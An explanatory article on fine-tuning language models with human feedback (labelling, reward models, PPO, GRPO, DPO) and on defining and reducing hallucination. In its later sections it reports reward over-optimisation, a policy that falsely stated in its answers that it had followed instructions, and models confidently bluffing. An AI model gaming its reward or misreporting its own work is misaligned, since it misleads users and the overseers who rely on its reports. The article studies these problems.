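# Fine-Tuning Language Models with Human Feedback and Reducing Hallucination

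## What a language model is trained to do, and what counts as a hallucination

Fine-tuning with human feedback trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. Hallucination is the tendency of such models to state false or unsupported things fluently and confidently. Developers adopted fine-tuning with human feedback partly in the hope of reducing hallucination. This could work because people who compare two answers should prefer the true one. But people can reward only what they notice, and a well-written falsehood can look much like a good answer.

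### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

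Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to "your" and "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

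A whole answer works the same way. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *yₘ*, the probability of the answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, true or false, and the formula doesn't refer to truth. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) uses these probabilities to describe hallucination as the case where a false answer gets a higher probability than a true one. That seems too narrow. For example, a model might give someone's real birthday a probability of 3% and spread the other 97% evenly over the remaining 364 dates, about 0.27% each. The real date is then more than ten times as likely as any other, but a program that draws from those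 probabilities will still print a wrong date 97% of the time.

The probabilities come from pretraining. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Researchers call the resulting model a base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model learns many facts during pretraining, because a fact such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict the words that follow the title.

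### Why developers fine-tune

A good predictor of text is not necessarily a good assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which an early GPT model responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer, but it is quite a sensible prediction because a line like that might well follow the prompt in a list of similar exercises.

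The same prompt shows why prediction does not guarantee truth either. Suppose the model had explained the landing. Some web pages describe what the astronauts did, and others claim that a film studio staged it. Pretraining raises the probability of whatever each page contains. The accurate account usually ends up more probable because it is more common in the text, but that is a weaker safeguard than a training signal that favours accuracy.

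Newer base models are more capable than this example suggests. According to the slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, better mixtures of training data are making them more flexible. In one example from the slides, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, but then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A user who asked for one name would have to stop the model by hand. Developers address this problem by fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material.

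Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model to predict tokens, but on prompts paired with the answers it should give. For example, a prompt might ask for a translation of a Spanish sentence, paired with the answer "It didn't have a laundry facility." The model learns to predict only the answer's tokens, given the prompt. A dataset may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and models seem to learn from it to follow instructions in general, including ones outside the dataset. However, SFT includes no examples of bad answers, because the model is trained to imitate every answer in the dataset.

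In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation (the temperature) into a probability for each action (heater on or heater off). The reward is a number that measures how good the result was. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, but over many trials, actions that bring more reward become more probable. For a language model, the observation is the prompt, the action is usually a complete answer, and the policy is the model itself, which starts out well trained instead of random. The entire answer normally gets a single reward, so if it contains nine good sentences and one invented citation, the reward doesn't show that the citation was the problem.

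A program can check an arithmetic result against a known answer, which gives a verifiable reward, but most of what people ask can't be checked this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions become the reward. Jurafsky and Martin show some pairs adapted from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such choices. For "What is malaria?" the preferred answer quotes a health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Another prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer begins "I don't really know" and then falsely asserts that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies, while the rejected answer is just "Yes." Jurafsky and Martin say that training on such pairs still seems to help, as long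 as the preferred answer is the better of the two. This is less reassuring for truthfulness, because the better answer can still be false.

### False, unsupported, or something else

In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at the company, and got three different titles, all wrong. They asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?", and each confidently made up an answer. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the initials.

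A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated claim that has either of two quite different faults. The claim may be false, or the source given to the model may not support it.

Researchers often call a false claim about the world a failure of factuality, and a claim that the source text doesn't support a failure of faithfulness. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In the first, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. In the second, a model summarises an article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but writes that the company beat expectations. A reader can catch the second error from the article alone. A summary can also be factual but unfaithful if it adds a true fact that appears nowhere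 in the article, and earlier work on summarisation counts this as hallucination too. That work also distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute.

Reasoning errors are different from hallucinations. For example, a model might correctly say that December has 31 days, January 31 and February 28, but then add them up to 80. Not everyone separates the two. Anh-Hoang and colleagues list "logical hallucination" as a separate type, while the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) places logical errors under faithfulness.

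A model can produce falsehoods without inventing anything, by repeating common misconceptions. For example, if it generates the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, it is reproducing something that many people wrote. TruthfulQA is a test for falsehoods of this sort. They should be treated separately because a popular error may have plenty of support in the training text, so a method that relies on signs of uncertainty in the model could easily miss it.

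To deceive deliberately, a model would have to represent the truth internally and produce something else because doing so misleads the listener. A wrong dissertation title alone is not evidence of this, since the model may not represent the correct title. As Jurafsky and Martin caution, words like "know" and "deceive" are shorthand when applied to a machine, and they can suggest an intention that a language model lacks.

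### The dispute over the definition

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model's prompt includes a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

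They propose stating the assumptions behind every test: what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. A hallucination is then any claim in the output that is false under those assumptions. The reply about Holmes is a hallucination only if the passage takes priority over the real world. A report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means very little until the reader knows which assumptions the test used.

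Liu and colleagues' definition has some awkward results. In one of their examples, a model says that Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. They mark the claim "unknown" instead of false, so by their rule it is not a hallucination, although it would seem to fit the older notion of an extrinsic hallucination. Bluffing is a bigger difficulty. They want to reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, and they set aside cases where a model may represent its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to sound sure. Their formal test, however, depends only on what the output claims. The same false sentence can come from a wrong internal picture or from a bluff, and the test flags both. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to rewards for guessing, so if bluffs are excluded, much of what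 they study would no longer count as hallucination. They avoid the issue by analysing an abstract set of errors, having noted that vague answers with several claims make hallucination hard to define and measure.

Another group would define hallucination separately from factual truth. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, checks a claim against the model's input or its training data. It uses "extrinsic" for a conflict with the training data, which differs from the summarisation researchers' use of the term. Under this definition, an answer that has become outdated is not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same separation, arguing that hallucination can be judged using only the evidence the model was supposed to use, without the outside authority needed to judge factuality. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025)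 objects to the split between factuality and faithfulness, arguing that it confuses where an error comes from with how a judge checks it.

The objection is a strong one, and a researcher looking for causes should probably separate falsehoods a model learned from its training data from those it made up. But training data is hard to use as the standard because companies rarely publish it, and a misconception common in the data would not count as a hallucination. An outdated or widely repeated falsehood harms someone relying on the answer as much as a newly invented one, which is a good reason to keep the broad definition and to check what each reported figure counts.

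### Abstention and calibration

A model can also abstain, by saying "I don't know" or, in the account of Kalai and colleagues, by asking for more context. A question with a single right answer can therefore lead to a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI reports how often each occurred for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy is almost the same, but o4-mini's error rate, the share of all questions it got wrong, is nearly three times as high.

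The newer model attempted 48% of the questions and got 26% of the total wrong, so more than half of its attempts failed. It abstained often, but evidently not always on the right questions. Abstaining can also prevent a false claim without completing the task. Liu and colleagues describe a web-browsing program that has failed to detect a "Submit" button. It can admit that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still fails the task.

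To abstain well, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each at 70% confidence, about 70 of them are right. A model is overconfident if only 50 of those answers are right, and underconfident if 90 are. The confidence may be a number inside the model or may be expressed in its wording, and Jurafsky and Martin note that models use words like "definitely" even when they are wrong.

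Calibration doesn't measure how much knowledge a model has. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong 30 times in 100. OpenAI illustrates this with questions in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be correct. Calibration is useful as a warning, because a person who can tolerate only one error in ten knows not to rely on answers given with 70% confidence.

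A reward based on what people like does not automatically produce any of this. Early evidence that training on approval makes a model more truthful was encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and rankings, made up facts less often than GPT-3 but still made them up. Because InstructGPT learned from written examples as well as from people's preferences, comparing it with GPT-3 cannot show how much of the improvement came from the preferences.

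## Turning human judgements into a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early example of a company turning people's judgements of answers into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes who made the judgements, what instructions they received and how a second model learned to predict their choices. The model is long out of date, but a recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), still presents InstructGPT's procedure as the standard form of RLHF.

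### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates ranked answers the same way as the researchers. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

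The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, as well as most of the 12,725 prompts in its training set. They also compared answers that models had produced for another set of 33,207 training prompts, about four-fifths of which came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only about one in eight was an open question like "Who is Batman?"

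For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each answer therefore appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it memorised its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new answers. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem.

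The instructions on truthfulness changed during the project. Contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned from these judgements. OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluations, and the guidelines printed in the paper come from that later stage. They define a truthful summary as one that adds no invented details. If a question has a false premise, such as why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Even these guidelines let contractors prefer a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful and the subject is not a high-stakes one like medicine or law.

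### Why raters compare answers

Recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, and Lambert considers this a core reason preference data works so well. Someone who can't write a decent poem can still say which of two poems is better. Liu, Shi and Sun add that qualities such as tone and politeness are hard to teach through examples, because there is no single correct response.

Scoring answers one at a time requires every rater to use the scale in the same way. If one rater gives 7 out of 10 to any decent answer and another gives 5, the difference comes from the raters, not the answers. Comparing answers only requires raters to put them in order. Some projects also ask how strongly the rater prefers an answer. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this, but Lambert notes that the researchers still reduced each rating to a simple choice between answers before training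 the reward model.

The advantage of comparing answers over writing them is smaller for factual claims. A rater choosing between two answers that give different dates for a battle has to look up the date, just as someone writing the answer would.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer gives a probability to each possible next token, while the new layer gives a single score, *r*, to a whole answer. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

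To connect scores with choices, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

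The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models, includes a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer (A) a score of 1.2 and the Zuma answer (B) a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts about a 69% chance that a rater will choose A.

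Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the rater's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 31%, the loss is 1.17. Either way, training pushes the two scores in the direction of the rater's choice, with a strength proportional to the probability the model had given the other outcome. A choice of B therefore pushes the scores more than twice as hard as a choice of A. Over many thousands of pairs, features that raters tend to favour come to raise the score.

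The reward model's prediction and loss depend only on the difference between two scores, so a score has no meaning by itself. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.4. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero, but this was only a convention. No score marks the point at which an answer becomes true or acceptable. If both answers in a pair invent a citation and one is better written, the reward model learns to favour the better writing, and nothing in the comparison shows that either citation is false.

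### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale of quality. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.8 higher than C, then A scores 1.6 higher than C, and raters should prefer A to C 83% of the time. Real preferences can violate this assumption. Raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, and no set of three scores can represent all three preferences.

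The model also treats raters as interchangeable. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. The reward models were therefore nearly as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller was.

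It is hard to say how much better the reward model could have been. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally contested, each labeller would side with the majority about 84% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority view would match a labeller's choice just as often. If labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no model could match their choices more than about 73% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires several labels per comparison, but OpenAI collected only one for most comparisons to save money.

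Later datasets with repeated labels show that the disagreement is often more than noise. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that raters preferred opposite answers in 45.6% of the examples in one such dataset, MultiPref. In another, HelpSteer2, people rated single answers from 0 to 4. Their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5% of examples. Their correctness ratings differed that much on 42.0%, though correctness should be less a matter of taste. Some of these raters presumably missed errors that others caught.

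A single score doesn't show how strongly raters hold their preferences or how much they disagree. A predicted preference of 69% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that 69% of raters are sure of A and the other 31% are sure of B. Suppose that 90 raters mildly prefer the more readable of two answers about a drug, while ten pharmacists reject it because the dose is dangerous. The Bradley-Terry model gives the readable answer a much higher score and treats the pharmacists' judgements as noise. Averaging how much each answer helps or harms people could easily reverse the ranking.

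The label also doesn't record the reasons for a choice. The rater in the PRISM example may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because the name was right, because the answer was longer or because it sounded careful, and the label would be the same in each case. OpenAI's labellers also gave answers an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about them, from a list that included one on hallucination. But the loss uses only the order of the answers, so a hallucination affected the reward only if it changed the ranking.

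The label also doesn't record whether the rater checked anything. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much checking matters. They began with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across a set of tests, and had the same people label similar batches of new pairs under three conditions. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the new labels raised the average by only 0.4 points, to 71.4. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1. The full protocol, which required raters to check factual claims with a search engine and run any code, raised it to 74.2. Raters could also consult other AI models under this protocol, so the gain may not be due to searching alone, and the tests cover much more than factual accuracy.

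Some newer designs try to keep more of the information. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. The range split into clusters on 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings nearly agreed, and on 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. The split is therefore a real but evidently rough signal of disagreement. For ordinary RLHF, the model averages the range into one number.

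*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) keeps some of the reasons behind a judgement. Its system, ReVeR, reads the prompt and writes a short list of criteria, and a judge model then assesses each answer against every item. Each strict requirement is worth one point, and all the graded qualities together are worth less than one, so elegant prose can't make up for a failed requirement. The judge can run a program to count words or check a format, but it relies on its own reading to assess meaning. Its verdict on a criterion such as "the dates are correct" is therefore only as reliable as its knowledge of the dates.

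### How well reward models do on tests

Reward models are usually tested on pairs of answers where the testers have already judged which is better. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing would get about 50%. By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on RewardBench, the most widely used test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements beyond about 80% on RewardBench did not consistently carry over to newer tests.

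Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. For the factuality questions, the researchers collected ordinary answers from language models and also told models to write answers with subtle errors. Two language models then judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed on whether it was accurate. The table gives some of the leading results as percentages.

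| Model | Overall | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The leading reward model failed on about 15% of the factuality questions. When a reward model fails on such a question, it has typically given its highest score to an answer containing an error, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to produce more such answers.

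On a test of real people's preferences, the same Skywork model predicted the choice 77.3% of the time, while most of the older reward models in the comparison scored between 59% and 64%. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer when the worse one has the more appealing style. In its hardest setting, an earlier Skywork model did so only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, while the new one did so 86.5% of the time. All these tests rely on a general idea of quality, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues overlooks how much preferences vary between users.

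Progress since then is harder to measure, because companies rarely publish the reward models they use. When Wang and colleagues compared public models in September 2026, a Skywork model from 2025 still had the highest average. General-purpose language models are becoming better judges, but their accuracy depends heavily on how people use them. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each answer in RewardBench 2 once, from 1 to 10, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It got 71.7% right. A fifth of the questions ended in a tie for first place, which counted as a mistake. Averaging eight scorings removed most of the ties and raised accuracy to 81.5%. A smaller, cheaper model achieved the best result, 85.8%. It also scored each answer eight times, and its prompt had one extra sentence explaining what to look for.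 These figures leave out one of the six areas, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

A high score on such a test does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the test scores predicted success with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Among those built from the same starting model as the policy, reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 on the test produced similarly good policies. Reward models built from a different starting model often did much worse, even when their test scores were high. Liu and Wang's comparison included reward models that judge answers in pairs against a list of criteria. The most accurate of these produced a policy that stated in its answers that it had followed the instructions, but scored lower on a test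 of instruction-following than it had before training.

### Who supplies the judgements now

According to Lambert, professional workers produce the preference data for the most popular models, mostly through specialist vendors. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The customer often discards much of the early data while refining the instructions with the vendor. Work on mathematical reasoning and coding is in especially high demand, and customers have to book it weeks ahead.

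This points to a growing need for raters with specialist knowledge, who should also be better at catching plausible falsehoods in their own field. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labellers to skip items that required expertise they lacked, which avoids careless labels but gives the reward model less guidance on technical questions. There is little public evidence on how much experts have helped. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

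Ordinary users supply judgements too. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies may use this feedback for training or only to compare models. The data costs little to collect and reflects real use, but users follow no protocol and don't have to check anything.

Language models now do a large share of the rating, although the proportion in the latest commercial systems is unknown. Skywork's reward models were trained on 26 million pairs, far more than people could have examined. Human raters carefully labelled a small part, and language models and earlier reward models labelled the rest. In an early trial, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the language models' prompts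 added 0.9 points.

AI raters can also pass on their own habits. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models, possibly because their training data included such text. On average, the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers, but for some it explained between 4% and 16%. Shared factual errors would be harder to detect, since language models also decided which answers counted as accurate in RewardBench 2. If those models make the same error as the AI raters behind a reward model, the test will count the reward model as correct when it prefers answers containing that error.

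## Training the language model against the reward

In the final stage of RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs prompts but no further human judgements. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts from customers.

### One training step

Training begins with two copies of the supervised fine-tuned model. It changes one copy, called the policy, and keeps the other, called the reference model, fixed as a record of where the policy started.

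In each step, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts a KL penalty from each score, based on the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. InstructGPT's penalty was 0.02 times the natural logarithm of this ratio. If training has made an answer a thousand times as probable, the penalty is 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14 points.

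Next, the algorithm compares the result with what the policy usually gets on such a prompt. A score of 1.2 is good if the policy normally gets 0.5, but poor if it normally gets 2. The *advantage* is the actual result minus the expected one. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more probable, including those of any invented citation, and a negative one makes them less probable.

InstructGPT's training went through about 500 batches of 512 answers each, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times.

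### The objective and its ideal solution

Over many steps, the algorithm is trying to find the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over answers *y* that the policy generates for prompt *x*, and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. A larger β increases the penalty for this divergence.

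This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the best policy, π*, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the equation for *r* and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest only when π equals π*.

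Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the better one scores 1 point more. With β = 0.5, the better answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so its probability rises to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. The policy stops there because raising the probability further would add more penalty than reward. With β = 2 the better answer would reach only 62%, and with β = 0.1 it would exceed 99.99%.

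The solution also shows that this kind of training can greatly increase or reduce fabrication, even when the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. For example, a reference model might answer a question about someone's birthday with "I don't know" half the time, the right date 10% of the time and wrong dates 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, a reward model that scores every date 1 point above "I don't know" would raise the total for dates to 88%, with the right date at about 18% and wrong dates at about 70%. If the reward model instead scored "I don't know" 1 point above every date, wrong dates would fall to under 10%.

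### PPO and GRPO

No one can compute the ideal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so algorithms move toward that policy through many small updates. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

PPO estimates the expected reward with a value function, a separate model trained alongside the policy. It also limits how far a batch of answers can push the policy. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a better-than-expected answer stops improving PPO's objective once this ratio passes 1.2. If the token's probability was 10%, for example, raising it above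 12% brings no further improvement for that batch. Similarly, lowering the probability of a token in a worse-than-expected answer stops improving the objective once the ratio falls below 0.8.

With this limit, known as clipping, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without any limit, the average was −0.39. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, clipping restrains each update relative to a very recent version of the policy, so many small updates can still take the policy far from the reference model.

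The value function takes a lot of memory and computation because it is often about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, doesn't use one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are 1 and −1, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when fewer answers in the group are right.

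According to Lambert, GRPO users often sample far more answers per prompt than PPO users, because GRPO computes the advantage only by comparing answers within a group. Standard implementations of GRPO add the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL term can change the model. So if factual questions earn a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, the reward does not push the model away from its wrong answers when it never produces the right one.

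### Removing the separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by reading the ideal solution backwards. Normally, one starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. But if a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal what that reward was:

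$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. In the example with two answers, the policy moved from 50% each to 88% and 12%. The logarithms of the two ratios differ by 2, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives the original reward difference of 1.

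Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here *y_w* is the answer the rater preferred and *y_l* is the one the rater rejected. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

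In the DPO paper's tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising text and answering single prompts. It also takes much less compute because it needs no sampling during training. However, the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset. If it starts to invent something that appears in none of those answers, it receives no score that would correct this. The loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can improve while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater has compared.

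Lambert writes that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out" over simpler ones such as DPO, though he concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify.

### When the score rises and quality falls

All of these methods optimise an imperfect prediction of what people prefer. Optimising a policy hard enough for high scores will produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this develops during training.

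Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a policy against each smaller model, with no KL penalty, and tracked the policy's scores from both that model and the gold model.

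The score from the smaller model kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed the formula

$$\text{gold score} = d \,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models reached higher peaks, and more comparisons also helped, though reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

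Random error in the reward model would not explain the fall on its own. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Selecting answers with higher scores then selects for noise as well as quality, so each extra point of score adds only half a point of quality on average, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern. For instance, the reward model might badly overrate unusual answers that it never saw in training.

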